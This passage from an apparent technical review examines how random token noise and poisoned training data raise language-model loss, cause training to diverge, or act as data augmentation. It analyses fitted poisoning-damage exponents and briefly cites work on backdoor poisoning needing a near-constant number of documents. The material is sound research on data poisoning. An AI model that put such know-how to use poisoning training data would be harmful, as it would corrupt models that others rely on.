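Their first lemma concerns numerical measurements with Gaussian errors of variance σ². D such measurements carry as much information as D/σ² measurements with unit variance. If Q is defined as 1/σ², effective data is D × Q, so the exponent on Q is 1.

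The second lemma concerns binary classification when a share η of the labels is flipped at random. A learner can correct its loss for the flips so that it is right on average, but the correction divides by 1 − 2η, which makes the estimate noisier. The effective amount of data falls from D to D × (1 − 2η)². This is 64% of D when 10% of the labels are flipped, and zero when 50% are flipped, because the labels are then completely random.

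The paper approximates this second factor as Q², which is too high. Near Q = 1, the true factor is about Q⁴. At Q = 0.9, for example, it is 0.64, whereas 0.9² is 0.81 and 0.9⁴ is 0.66. Neither lemma closely describes a language model reading random tokens.

Subramanyam and colleagues then compare their fitted γ of 0.40 with these theoretical exponents. Since 0.40 is less than 1, they conclude that effective data "decays sublinearly with quality" and that language models are more robust than the theory predicts. This comparison mixes up two exponents. By their own definition, the loss depends on effective data raised to the power β, so

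B/(D_eff)^β = B/(D^β Q^γ)

D_eff = D × Q^(γ/β)

One of their proofs contains the same relation, with γ equal to β times the exponent for the data, so γ/β is the number to compare with theory. Recalculated here from the paper's constants, this ratio is 1.01 for language modelling and 0.69 for translation. Effective data therefore falls roughly in proportion to the share of clean samples in language modelling, and is sublinear only in translation.

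One billion tokens with half the samples corrupted give about the same validation loss as 496 million clean tokens. Deleting the corrupted samples would leave 500 million, so they contribute almost nothing, even though half their tokens are correct. γ is small mostly because the loss responds slowly to any change in the amount of data.

The result was slightly better when Subramanyam and colleagues scored the same language models on unseen data. The fitted constants gave a γ/β of 0.84 or 0.86, depending on the method, which makes a corrupted sample worth roughly a tenth of a clean one at 50% corruption.

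The result is worse at ten billion tokens. According to the clean part of the law, the measured loss at 50% corruption is what a model would reach with clean data equal to about 38% of the total. Deleting the corrupted samples would leave 50%, so if this estimate is right, training on them was worse than deleting them. The exact percentage is unreliable because the fit was already inaccurate at this size.

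The translation datasets double in size, so a half-corrupted dataset can be compared directly with a clean one half its size, without a fitted law. The average loss was 1.794 nats with one million sentence pairs, half of them corrupted, and 1.849 with half a million clean pairs. With two million pairs, half of them corrupted, it was 1.466, compared with 1.571 for one million clean pairs. Adding corrupted pairs lowered the loss both times, which fits with the use of padding, a milder form of corruption, in these runs.

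### Separating the noise from the missing text

The language runs increased in size by a factor of ten each time, so they don't allow the same check. Guo and colleagues' experiments do. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on C4, with whole sequences replaced by random tokens, for 10,000 steps and, in separate runs, for 20,000. A 20,000-step run at 50% noise contains as much clean text as a 10,000-step run without noise.

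The noisy run ended at a validation loss of 3.656 nats and the shorter clean run at 3.627. The extra 10,000 steps' worth of random tokens therefore raised the loss by 0.029 nats, about four times the standard deviation across the noisy runs. The longer clean run ended at 3.506, which is 0.150 nats below the noisy run. Of that difference, 0.121 nats came from the missing clean text and 0.029 from the noise.

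If clean loss falls linearly with the logarithm of training tokens, the same two clean runs can be used to estimate the split at lower noise levels. The estimates in the third column are recalculated on this assumption, except at 50%, where no interpolation is needed.

| Random sequences | Measured rise after 20,000 steps | Rise expected from missing clean text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.023 nats | 0.018 nats |
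| 30% | 0.076 nats | 0.062 nats |
| 50% | 0.150 nats | 0.121 nats |

Missing text explains about four fifths of the rise at each level. A curve closer to the scaling law would put the share nearer 70% at 10% noise. The remainder is still far above the ideal-model limit for whole corrupted documents, so training on noise does some harm of its own. But an experimenter who compares only clean and noisy runs of equal length will overestimate that harm several times over.

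### Why the percentages can't be compared directly

"5% noise" in Ru and colleagues' experiment and "10% noise" in Subramanyam and colleagues' both mean that 5% of tokens are wrong. At that share, loss rises by 0.2% in the first experiment. In the second, the rise ranges from 0.009 nats with ten billion training tokens to 0.058 nats with 0.1 billion. Because the rise depends so much on the length of training, comparing the two results by noise level alone doesn't show which model is more resistant to noise.

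The two experiments differ most in how they treated the clean text. Ru and colleagues kept all of it and trained on it many times, while Subramanyam and colleagues overwrote some of it and trained on the rest once, so their model never saw the original version of a corrupted sample. At 0.1 billion tokens, every lost sample hurt because the model was still improving quickly. In Ru and colleagues' GPT-2 runs, the model had probably learned most of what it could from the text before training ended.

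The form of the noise differs too, and fully random sequences are easier to recognise than half-random ones. When 20% of tokens were wrong, validation loss rose by about 0.03 nats for Ru and colleagues and by 0.066 nats for Subramanyam and colleagues with ten billion tokens. We can't tell from these experiments how much of that gap comes from the form of the noise and how much from repetition.

Percentage increases in loss are also hard to compare across papers, because the loss per token depends on the text and the tokenizer. Ru and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and Subramanyam and colleagues used one of about 128,000. A larger vocabulary usually splits text into fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict, so the same rise in nats per token represents a different amount of damage per page.

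If repetition and intact clean text explain the small rise in GPT-2, other models should also recover from added noise when they train for long enough. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested something close to this. They took 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text and added documents made of random strings, drawn from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters. They trained models of several sizes for many passes and averaged the loss over three cleaner text collections. A model with 15 million parameters had a higher loss with the added strings than without them, and longer training did not close the gap. For larger models, the gap narrowed until the two losses nearly matched.

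## How does the damage grow with the corrupted share and the size of the model?

Clean validation loss usually rises slightly faster than in proportion to the corrupted share. In the experiments of the previous section, going from 10% to 50% corruption made the rise five to ten times larger. Some runs fail, meaning that the loss climbs and never comes back down, and this has happened in a deep model with only 5% noise. Deeper models fail more often, but the evidence is mixed on whether larger models have a greater rise in loss when training doesn't fail.

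### A power law for gradual damage

Halder and colleagues studied gradual damage in models from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, built like OLMo, an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained each model at several poison rates and compared it with a matching clean model. Their poison rate ε is the share of training tokens that belong to poisoned sequences. They found that the relative rise in clean perplexity, Δ, roughly follows a power law:

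Δ ≈ C ε^a

The constant C sets the overall level of damage, and the exponent a sets how fast it grows. Doubling the poison multiplies the damage by 2^a, so the damage doubles if a = 1 and quadruples if a = 2. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope a.

The exponent matters most for small amounts of poison. The effect of small amounts is hard to measure, so researchers who study general damage use a lot of poison and then have to extrapolate downwards. The table shows what different exponents would imply if 10% poison raised perplexity by 5%.

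| Exponent a | Damage at 10% poison | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.16% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.05% | 0.0005% |

At 0.1% poison, the first and last rows differ by a factor of 1,000.

The exponents that Halder and colleagues fitted were not whole numbers, and they changed during training. The exponent *a* started near 1, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. Gibberish and French poison both gave approximate power laws, and the fits were more stable for the larger models.

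### Why a smooth loss gives an exponent of two

A fractional exponent is surprising because, as Halder and colleagues prove, a smooth training objective normally gives a = 2. Let θ₀ be the best parameters for clean data. With a share ε of poison, training minimises

L(θ) = (1 − ε)L_clean(θ) + εL_poison(θ)

At θ₀, the clean loss is at the bottom of a valley, so its slope is zero and only the poison pulls on the parameters. The strength of this pull is εg, where g is the slope of the poison loss at θ₀. The curvature of the clean loss, H, resists the pull, and the two balance at

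θ − θ₀ ≈ −εH⁻¹g

The clean loss rises with the square of this distance, so

rise in clean loss ≈ (ε²/2) gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g

where G is the curvature of the clean validation loss.

A model with one parameter shows the same quadratic growth. If the clean loss is θ²/2, the poison loss is (θ − 1)²/2, and a share ε of the data is poisoned, the mixed loss is lowest at θ = ε, where the clean loss is ε²/2. With 1% poison the clean loss is 0.00005, and with 2% it is 0.0002, four times as much.

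The formal proof requires both losses to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes them exactly near θ₀. The rise in loss is then also a power series in ε, with only whole powers, and it has no ε¹ term because the slope at θ₀ is zero. The rise therefore cannot follow a law such as ε^1.3, a restriction that Halder and colleagues call the analyticity barrier.

A real language model may not meet the conditions. The clean loss must curve upwards in every direction, but in trained networks it is almost flat in many directions. The validation loss must also have zero slope at the starting point. If training stops early, or if the validation text differs from the training text, the slope is not zero and adds a term proportional to ε.

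Halder and colleagues consider this linear term and conclude that it can't explain the fractional exponents of their larger models. However, a linear and a quadratic term together can look like a fractional power. If the damage is uε + vε², with u and v both positive, the slope on a logarithmic chart is

1 + vε/(u + vε)

The local exponent is close to 1 when there is little poison, exactly 1.5 where the two terms are equal, and close to 2 when there is a lot of poison. Over a narrow range of poison rates, such a curve is hard to distinguish from a true power law, so a fitted exponent of 1.3 is weak evidence that the smooth theory has failed.

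### Missing text gives an exponent near one

The theorem also leaves out the amount of data. In these experiments, 10% poison also meant 10% less clean text. Suppose that this is the only harm. In the quality-aware scaling law of Subramanyam and colleagues, the data term for clean text is B/D^β, and losing a share ε of the text raises the loss by

(B/D^β) × [(1 − ε)^(−β) − 1] ≈ β(B/D^β)ε

For small ε, the damage grows linearly with ε, so the exponent a is 1. With their β of 0.396, a is 1.08 around 10% corruption. It is higher for heavy corruption, because each further loss of the same size removes a larger fraction of the remaining text.

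The measured losses in the previous section give exponents of a similar size. Each exponent in the table below is calculated from the rises in loss at 10% and 50% corruption. A small rise in loss is almost equal to the relative rise in perplexity.

| Experiment | Exponent between 10% and 50% corruption |
|---|---|
| Subramanyam and colleagues, 0.1 billion tokens | 1.0 |
| Subramanyam and colleagues, 1 billion tokens | 1.3 |
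| Subramanyam and colleagues, 10 billion tokens | 1.4 |
| Guo and colleagues, 20,000 steps | 1.2 |
| Missing text only, from the scaling law | 1.2 |

None of these exponents is close to 2. In the first three rows, the exponent rises with longer training, as it did in Halder and colleagues' larger models. Missing text may matter less as training goes on, so more of the remaining damage comes from the noise itself, which may grow faster than linearly. But each exponent is estimated from only two corruption levels. The rise at ten billion tokens and 10% corruption was only 0.009 nats, so an error of up to 0.002 nats in either direction would put the exponent anywhere from 1.3 to 1.6.

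Halder and colleagues did not separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the missing text. Their fitted exponents therefore describe both effects together, and the missing text alone would pull the exponents towards 1.

### How rare, large values can give a fractional exponent

Halder and colleagues try to explain the fractional exponent by heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are rare but large enough to affect the average. Insurance claims are one example. Suppose an insurer estimates its average claim from records in which a share ε of the claims is fraudulent. To limit the effect of the fraud, it counts any claim above a cap τ as τ. Lowering the cap reduces how much each fraudulent claim can distort the estimate, but it also cuts off more of the genuine large claims.

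If the chance of a claim above u falls as u^(−q), with q greater than 1, the cap lowers the estimate by an amount proportional to τ^(−β), where β = q − 1. Fraud raises it by an amount proportional to ετ^γ, and γ = 1 if every fraudulent claim reaches the cap. The two errors are of the same size when

τ ≈ ε^(−1/(β + γ))

Each is then proportional to ε^(β/(β + γ)). The loss depends on the square of the error, so

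a = 2β/(β + γ)

For q = 3 and γ = 1, the exponent is 4/3. If fraud becomes eight times rarer, the insurer can double the cap. The error from cutting off genuine claims then falls to a quarter. The error from fraud also falls to a quarter, because fraudulent claims are eight times rarer but can be twice as large. The loss falls to a sixteenth, whereas with a smooth objective it would have fallen to a sixty-fourth. This difference depends on the cap changing with the amount of fraud. If genuine claims had no heavy tail, β would be very large and the exponent would return to 2.

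Halder and colleagues prove this rule under general conditions and then fully work out one model, a linear regression in which each training example carries information about only one of many coefficients. They find a = 2 − 2/q when every coefficient has plenty of examples and a = q/(q + 2) when each has only a few. For q = 3, these are 1.33 and 0.6.

The two exponents differ because clean examples can offset poisoned ones only if there are enough of them. With thousands of examples for every coefficient, a little poison moves each estimate slightly, but when a coefficient has only two or three, a single poisoned example can ruin its estimate. In that case, reducing the poison ruins fewer estimates but leaves each ruined one badly wrong, so the total damage falls slowly. Simulations matched both formulas for q between 1.5 and 4. At q = 2, the exponent fell from 1.0 to 0.5 as examples became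 scarcer.

The poisoning in this regression is more adversarial than random token replacement because its false values grow with the cap. Random tokens don't adapt in this way, so the proved exponents don't automatically apply to random replacement.

### Does this happen in language models?

Halder and colleagues suggest that in language models, training time acts as the cap. The loss is steep in some directions of parameter space and nearly flat in others, and training moves fastest along the steep ones. After a training time T, the model has learned the directions whose curvature is well above 1/T and has hardly moved along the flatter ones. Longer training raises the cap, so the model learns more of the clean signal, but the poison can also push it further along the flat directions.

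The idea requires very flat directions to be common enough. Halder and colleagues checked this on a clean model with 168 million parameters, trained on three billion tokens. The share of directions with curvature below a small value x was roughly proportional to x^0.3. They also computed a ratio that tends to 1 for a power law with an exponent this small, and to 2 if the share falls faster than any power law as x shrinks. At the smallest curvature they could resolve, the ratio was between 1.01 and 1.06. This is good evidence of a heavy tail, but it comes from only one model at one point in training.

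The rest of the link is hypothetical. Halder and colleagues assume how the unlearned clean signal and the influence of the poison are spread over the flat directions. With the most neutral choices, their formula becomes

a = 2 − 2/(2 + α)

where α is the exponent they measured. An α of 0.3 gives a = 1.13. Missing text alone gives 1.08 at around 10% corruption, so even if the theory is right, it would be very hard to confirm from perplexity curves.

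The experiments also don't match the conditions under which the theory predicts its special fractional exponent. For a fixed training time, the theory's formula for damage contains only a linear and a quadratic term in ε. If both are positive, the slope on a logarithmic chart lies between 1 and 2. The fractional exponent appears only when each poison rate is measured at its own crossover time, which is longer for smaller rates, but the experiments compared all the rates at the same training time. To connect the two, Halder and colleagues assume that their training runs were about as long as the crossover time. The smaller models' exponents fell towards values below 1, which the theory also gives only when each rate is measured at its own crossover time.

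The analyticity barrier and the regression exponents are proved, the power law is an empirical fit, and its explanation in language models is a hypothesis. Halder and colleagues warn that the exponent may change at very small poison rates, so the fitted line is unreliable for attacks that use a tiny share of the data. It does not apply to backdoors, for which *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

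### Do larger models suffer more gradual damage?

Halder and colleagues' larger models had both a higher a and a higher C at the end of their planned training. Whether a larger model suffers more damage can still depend on the poison rate. For example, a small model with C = 0.3 and a = 1 and a large one with C = 0.6 and a = 1.25 (invented values) would suffer equal damage at a poison rate of about 6%. The large model would suffer more damage than the small one above that rate and less below it.

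The models trained for different lengths, which complicates the comparison between sizes. The 135-million-parameter model trained on 8.7 billion tokens, or 64 per parameter, and the 774-million-parameter model on 16.5 billion, or 21 per parameter. The largest model has a listed budget of 39.9 billion tokens, although the formula for setting the budgets gives 19.9 billion. Since the exponents drift during training, some of the apparent effect of size could come from differences in training length.

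Other experiments give little evidence that gradual damage is worse in larger models. Ru and colleagues found that 5% noise did about as little harm to a larger GPT-2 model as to one a sixth of its size. Mohri and colleagues' larger models recovered from added random strings better than their smallest model did.

### When training fails outright

The averages above describe runs that finished normally. Zhang and colleagues studied runs that diverged, in models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. They counted a run as diverged if its training loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its lowest value so far for at least 600 consecutive steps, which excludes brief spikes. A 0.5 nat increase in loss raises perplexity by about 65%.

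Whether a run diverges depends heavily on chance. Zhang and colleagues show four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 15% noise, identical except for the random seed. Two diverged and two continued to improve, one of them despite a brief spike. They therefore trained each configuration with 20 seeds and reported the percentage of runs that diverged. As a control, they trained every model size on clean data with the same settings and 20 seeds, and none of those runs diverged.

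The number of distinct tokens in the noise made a large difference. In a 540-million-parameter model with 55% inserted noise, Zhang and colleagues drew the noise from 5, 50, 500, 5,000, 50,000 or all 200,000 tokens of the vocabulary. Training diverged more often when the set was smaller. Which tokens were in the set made almost no difference. Sets of five tokens that each appeared about 12 million times in the clean text were about as harmful as sets of tokens that never appeared in it.

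Noise drawn from only a few tokens is the most dangerous but also the easiest to fit, which seems backwards if predictability matters. An ideal model has a loss of 1.6 nats on noise drawn from five tokens and 12.2 nats on noise drawn from 200,000. In Ru and colleagues' experiment, noise concentrated on fewer tokens also gave a lower clean loss than near-uniform noise, so noise that does less gradual damage can evidently carry a higher risk of failure.

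Inserting noise tokens between the original ones also caused more divergence than overwriting the originals, at least with a noise vocabulary of five. Both results may occur because inserted noise from a tiny vocabulary is easy to recognise and worth skipping to reach the useful words just after it. Learning to skip it could make the model's attention extremely selective, which is a known source of instability. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

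Developers of real models have seen similar trouble with repetitive text. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the software company JetBrains, traces two early loss spikes to sequences with very few distinct tokens, such as a single token repeated through the whole context. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the second generation of OLMo models, describes many long repeated phrases in the batches where spikes occurred, but the same sequence could cause a spike in a larger model and not in a smaller one, or in one ordering of the data and not after reshuffling. These cases fit the finding that a small set of tokens is especially risky, although they involved spikes rather than full divergences, and repetitive rather than random text.

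### Depth matters more than width

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of model size using the most harmful noise they had found, which inserted tokens drawn from a set of five. When they increased depth and width together, larger models diverged more often at the same noise level, and models of every size diverged more often as noise increased. They then varied depth and width separately.

| What changed | Layers | Width | Parameters | Effect on divergence |
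|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 10 | 1,024 to 4,096 | 542 million to 3.4 billion | Small |
| Depth | 5 to 35 | 2,048 | 1.1 to 2.5 billion | Large increase |

The 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs at 5% noise, although it had fewer parameters than the widest 10-layer model. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor measure of the risk of divergence.

The 15% failure rate represents three of 20 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends from about 3% to 38%. A clean configuration with a true failure rate of 10% could also show no failures in 20 runs, which would happen about one time in eight. On its own, the comparison of three failures with none is therefore weak evidence for an effect of noise. The main evidence is the steady rise in failures across noise levels, up to 70% noise, where all 20 runs of the 540-million-parameter model diverged.

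Part of the effect of depth may also come from the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues used maximal update parametrization to transfer the learning rate between model sizes. In its standard form, this method corrects for width but not for depth, so the same rate could have left the deeper models closer to instability before any noise was added. The deeper models were stable when trained on clean data, but those runs don't show how close they were to becoming unstable.

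Zhang and colleagues also tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Some subnetworks received more noise than others, but this did not make them unstable and ruin the run. At three sizes, these models diverged about as often as ordinary ones with the same number of active parameters, and the share of noise a subnetwork received had no relation to the size of its output.

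### Using attention to diagnose a failed run

When a run diverges, the developers need to know whether to clean the data or lower the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues found a measurement that separates the two causes in their experiments. A transformer decides which earlier tokens to use by comparing a query vector q for the current token with a key vector k for each earlier one. Each comparison gives an attention logit:

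z = (q · k)/√d

where d is the length of the vectors. The model turns these scores into weights that add up to one. If one token's score is 10 higher than another's, its weight is about 22,000 times larger. Scores in the thousands can therefore put nearly all the weight on one token, which destabilises training.

Zhang and colleagues recorded the largest attention logit at step 1,000, when the earliest divergences began. They compared clean runs at high learning rates with noisy runs at a lower one, choosing the settings so that both groups diverged about equally often. Configurations became unstable once the largest logit exceeded about 4,000 on clean data, or about 1,800 on noisy data. Even at 70% noise, the largest logit never reached 4,000. If a run diverges with a value between the two thresholds, noise is a more likely cause than a high learning rate.

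The same thresholds held for ordinary models with 540 million, 1.5 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and for one mixture-of-experts model. Above the threshold, at least one of a configuration's 20 seeds diverged, but others could remain stable. A second clue was that parameter values grew larger at higher learning rates but not with more noise.

The thresholds depend on the training schedule and on when they are measured, so other teams can't simply copy them. Wortsman and colleagues, who first described the high-learning-rate threshold in 2023, measured it at step 2,000 and put it at 10,000. Zhang and colleagues got 4,000 because they measured earlier, in shorter runs with a shorter warm-up. A developer with a different schedule would have to find new thresholds by deliberately making some small runs fail.

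Zhang and colleagues found that the logits grew because the query and key vectors became longer, not because they pointed in more similar directions. This suggested a remedy, QK-layernorm, which rescales both vectors to a standard length before they are compared. The vectors have 128 components, so after rescaling, no logit can exceed √128, or about 11, before any learned scaling factor. With QK-layernorm, none of the noisy runs diverged, even at 70% noise, but it does not remove the gradual damage. Among the stable runs without QK-layernorm, the loss on clean tokens rose with the noise level, and Zhang and colleagues recommend cleaning the data first.

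### How likely is this in practice?

Ru and colleagues reported that random noise causes no collapse, and both findings can be true. They used whole random sequences drawn from nearly the full vocabulary, while Zhang and colleagues scattered a few tokens through real documents. Ru and colleagues also ran each setting only once. Their 774-million-parameter model was trained with 5% noise and would have had 36 layers if it followed the standard GPT-2 design, about as many as the deep model that diverged in 15% of runs. At that rate, a single run would have an 85% chance of finishing normally.

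Zhang and colleagues' settings made failure easier to observe. They left out QK-layernorm, which many recent models include. Their peak learning rate was 0.0185 for a base width of 256. In the usual form of their scaling method, a model 1,024 wide would train most of its weights at about 0.0046, seven times the rate Halder and colleagues used at that width. For the tests of noise type and model size, they also followed a schedule designed for 15 trillion tokens but stopped after 20,000 steps, or about 5.2 billion tokens, when the learning rate had hardly begun to fall. The divergence percentages are therefore useful for comparing kinds of noise and model shapes, but not for estimating the risk in a modern training run.

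Short runs can also miss failures that come late. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, trained 404-million-parameter models, all with a form of query-key normalisation, on 96 billion tokens of web text with no added noise. At a high learning rate, the loss in one run looked normal for most of training, then began to rise and never recovered. They traced such failures to rounding errors in the final layer, where the scores for the next token had grown very large. Computing that layer at higher precision kept training stable for as long as they tested it.

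Training can therefore still diverge when attention is normalised, and a run that fails on noisy data may have failed for a reason other than the noise. The thresholds of 1,800 and 4,000 can only be used to tell whether noise or a high learning rate was the cause.

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues also studied brief spikes in models without learned scaling factors in their normalisation layers. Skipping the batch that triggered a spike and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only delayed the next one. They concluded that the model's parameters or the optimizer's state were partly responsible. Bad data may often destabilise a run that is already close to instability, in which case removing the batch doesn't fix the underlying problem.

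## Can random token replacement make a model better?

Random token replacement can improve a model that trains on a small dataset many times, if the noise changes only the model's inputs and never the tokens it learns to predict. On web text under these conditions, replacing 15% of the input tokens has lowered the best clean validation loss by 0.06 to 0.17 nats. When a model trains on its text only once or twice, the same noise raises the loss by a few hundredths of a nat.

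### New noise on every pass

Used this way, replacement is a form of data augmentation. The stored dataset stays clean, and the program draws new noise for the inputs at every training step.

Random token replacement is meant to limit overfitting, in which a model fits its training text more and more closely while its predictions on other text get worse. At a replacement rate of 15%, a 20-token stretch has only a 4% chance of staying intact in a given pass (0.85²⁰), so nearly every pass presents a different version of it.

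### Results on ten small corpora

Shin and Kim trained a 336-million-parameter model on ten corpora of 2.3 to 7.4 million tokens, with and without 15% replacement. They used three random seeds for eight of the corpora and two for the others. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, or about 22 passes through the largest corpora. They recorded the minimum loss (the lowest validation loss at any point in a run) and the final loss.

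| Corpus | Minimum loss without replacement | Minimum loss with replacement | Change in final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean web text | 4.91 | 4.85 | −0.93 |
| Japanese web text | 4.70 | 4.61 | −1.14 |
| Korean speech transcripts | 3.37 | 3.31 | −0.93 |
| Program code | 1.86 | 1.92 | −0.24 |
| Chess moves | 0.84 | 0.81 | −0.29 |
| System logs | 0.93 | 0.91 | −0.07 |
| SQL, table definitions only | 2.40 | 2.27 | −0.05 |
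| SQL, definitions and queries | 1.44 | 1.38 | −0.04 |
| Road-accident records | 0.17 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Census records | 0.26 | 0.32 | +0.06 |

Replacement lowered the average final loss on nine corpora and raised it on the census records. The two SQL improvements are no larger than the variation between seeds, though. On program code, replacement lowered the final loss but slightly raised the minimum loss.

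The large improvements in the last column come from comparing badly overfitted models. On Korean web text, the ordinary model's loss reached its minimum of 4.91 nats (a perplexity of about 136) after about four passes, then rose to 7.38 (about 1,600) by the end. With replacement, the loss ended at 6.45 (about 630). A developer who stopped the ordinary run after four passes would have a far better model than either final model.

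Shin and Kim describe the long runs as a deliberate stress test. They also note that developers often fix the length of training in advance instead of stopping when the loss is lowest, so the final loss still matters somewhat in practice.

### Why noisy inputs pull predictions towards the average

The shrinkage formula from the section on theory explains both the benefit and the cost:

Q = αP + (1 − α)π

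As before, P is the right prediction for the context, π is the overall token frequency, and α is the chance that the context token is genuine. Although the replacements are uniformly random, the prediction moves towards π, because π is the average of P over all the genuine tokens that the noise could have overwritten.

Suppose "leaves" makes up 0.1% of a corpus but 20% of the words that follow "ferry", and α is 0.85. The best prediction is 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.001, or about 0.170. The loss on "leaves" rises by 0.16 nats, from 1.61 to 1.77.

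Now suppose that an overfitted model was trained on only a few examples of "ferry", never followed by "leaves", and gives "leaves" a probability of 0.00001. The same formula raises that probability to about 0.00016 and lowers the loss from 11.5 to 8.7 nats. Shrinkage makes good predictions slightly worse but can greatly reduce the loss from overconfident ones.

The increase in loss also depends on how much the context changes a word's probability. If "leaves" had a probability of 0.2% after "ferry", only twice its overall frequency, the loss would rise by 0.08 nats instead of 0.16. Shrinkage therefore tends to do more harm on predictable text, where the right prediction is far from the average.

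*Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) showed that replacing context words at random is equivalent to a classical way of smoothing word-pair statistics. *Induced Model Matching* (2024) argues, however, that noise in the context matches classical smoothing only in select cases.

### Which part of the loss falls?

A lower validation loss doesn't show whether the model has learned the language better or is just overfitting less. To separate the two, Shin and Kim used an artificial source with 1,024 possible tokens, each depending only on the one before. They could calculate its entropy rate H exactly, which is the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach. They then split the final loss into four parts:

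final loss = H + approximation + estimation + memorisation

- **Approximation** is the loss above H that remains when the model has abundant data. They measured it with 140 million tokens, enough for a run with almost no repetition.
- **Estimation** is the extra loss at the minimum when the model has only two million tokens.
- **Memorisation** is the rise from that minimum to the end of training, after about 65 passes.

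They varied how predictable the source was. The table gives the results for three versions, in nats.

| Source | H | Replacement | Approximation | Estimation | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly predictable | 1.65 | No | 0.040 | 0.102 | 2.29 |
| Highly predictable | 1.65 | Yes | 0.081 | 0.177 | 2.41 |
| Less predictable | 5.02 | No | 0.066 | 0.212 | 4.78 |
| Less predictable | 5.02 | Yes | 0.120 | 0.157 | 2.02 |
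| Almost random | 6.81 | No | 0.072 | 0.057 | 5.39 |
| Almost random | 6.81 | Yes | 0.095 | 0.033 | 2.05 |

On the two less predictable sources, replacement cut the memorisation term by 58% and 62%. The approximation term rose and the estimation term fell by nearly the same amount, so the minimum loss did not change. Replacement helped only because the loss rose less after its minimum. On the highly predictable source, replacement increased all three terms.

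Random token replacement lowered the final loss, but the models were still useless by the end. On the source with an H of 5.02, the final loss was about 10.1 nats without replacement and 7.3 with it, both worse than the 6.9 from guessing uniformly among 1,024 tokens.

"Memorisation" is also a misleading name for the third term, because replacement made the models memorise more. Shin and Kim gave each model at least 1,024 tokens of a training sequence and checked whether it could reproduce the next 50 exactly. On the same source, the success rate was 55% without replacement and 79% with it. One possible reason is that recognising a memorised passage helps a model predict the right token when some of the preceding ones are wrong. Replacement reduced the harm that memorisation did to predictions on new text, but it is not a reliable way to stop a model from reciting its training data.

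### Why the cost comes first

Random replacement starts pulling predictions towards the average as soon as the model learns that some of its input tokens are unreliable. This helps only when predictions are overconfident, which happens only after the model has trained on the same text several times. In the runs with abundant data, the loss rose by at most 0.004 nats after its minimum, so there was almost no overfitting to remove. Replacement only increased the loss in these runs, by the 0.02 to 0.05 nats reported earlier.

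Yuan and colleagues also found that corrupting only the context harmed the model when they trained on billions of tokens with little or no repetition. At a 10% replacement rate, wrong words that fitted the preceding text raised the clean loss by 0.04 to 0.07 nats more than random words did, so random tokens are a relatively mild choice for augmentation.

Shin and Kim tested the timing on real text in runs planned for two to eight passes, with a learning rate that decayed over each run. The table shows how replacement changed the minimum loss.

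| Planned passes | Korean web text | Japanese web text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 4 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| 5 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 6 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| 8 | −0.17 | −0.10 |

After two passes, replacement hurt the model on both corpora. The eight-pass result slightly overstates the benefit of replacement, because the ordinary model reached its minimum loss about halfway through, before its learning rate had finished decaying. In a fairer comparison, where each method used its own best number of passes, replacement lowered the loss by 0.16 nats on Korean and 0.08 on Japanese. The Korean figure is an average of 0.05, 0.29 and 0.15 from three seeds, so its exact size is uncertain, but all six comparisons favoured replacement.

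### Masking, infilling and weight decay

Chen and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens of English web text, about one fortieth of the usual amount for that size, for at least 100 passes. They compared replacement with other kinds of augmentation, including masking and infilling. Masking overwrites input tokens with a special blank token. Infilling rearranges a passage so that the model reads the beginning and the end before predicting the middle.

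| Augmentation | Minimum loss | Pass at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Replacement, 5% | 3.912 | 20 |
| Replacement, 15% | 3.841 | 28 |
| Replacement, 30% | 3.865 | 44 |
| Masking, 15% | 3.910 | 28 |
| Masking, 30% | 3.923 | 40 |
| Infilling, half of passages | 3.947 | 16 |

Infilling's lowest loss was 0.068 nats below the baseline, but Chen and colleagues conclude that infilling gives essentially no benefit because its loss then climbed steeply and was above the baseline's by the 40th pass. For a developer who keeps the version of the model with the lowest loss, infilling did help, but less than replacement.

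They suggest that replacement beats masking because a random token is plausible, so the model has to work out that it is wrong. This is doubtful, since uniformly drawn tokens are rarely plausible. Their other explanation is more convincing: the blank token never appears when the model is tested, whereas random replacements are ordinary vocabulary tokens.

Augmentations can also interfere with each other. When the model sometimes had to predict a token up to five positions ahead, adding 15% replacement gave a minimum of 3.995, barely better than no augmentation. The same task with 5% replacement and half of the passages reversed gave the best result of all, 3.805. Replacing 15% of tokens probably makes the context too unreliable for predicting distant tokens.

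The size of these gains depends on what the developer has already done to prevent overfitting. Weight decay, the standard method, pulls the model's parameters towards zero during training. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens and reduced the loss from 3.88 to 3.42 nats by tuning the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together. Their tuned weight decay was much higher than the usual 0.1. Chen and colleagues used only 0.033, so some of the gain they saw may have come from replacement compensating for weak weight decay.

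Xu and colleagues then added masking to their tuned models. They kept the ordinary loss on clean text and added a second loss on a masked copy:

L = L(clean) + λL(masked)

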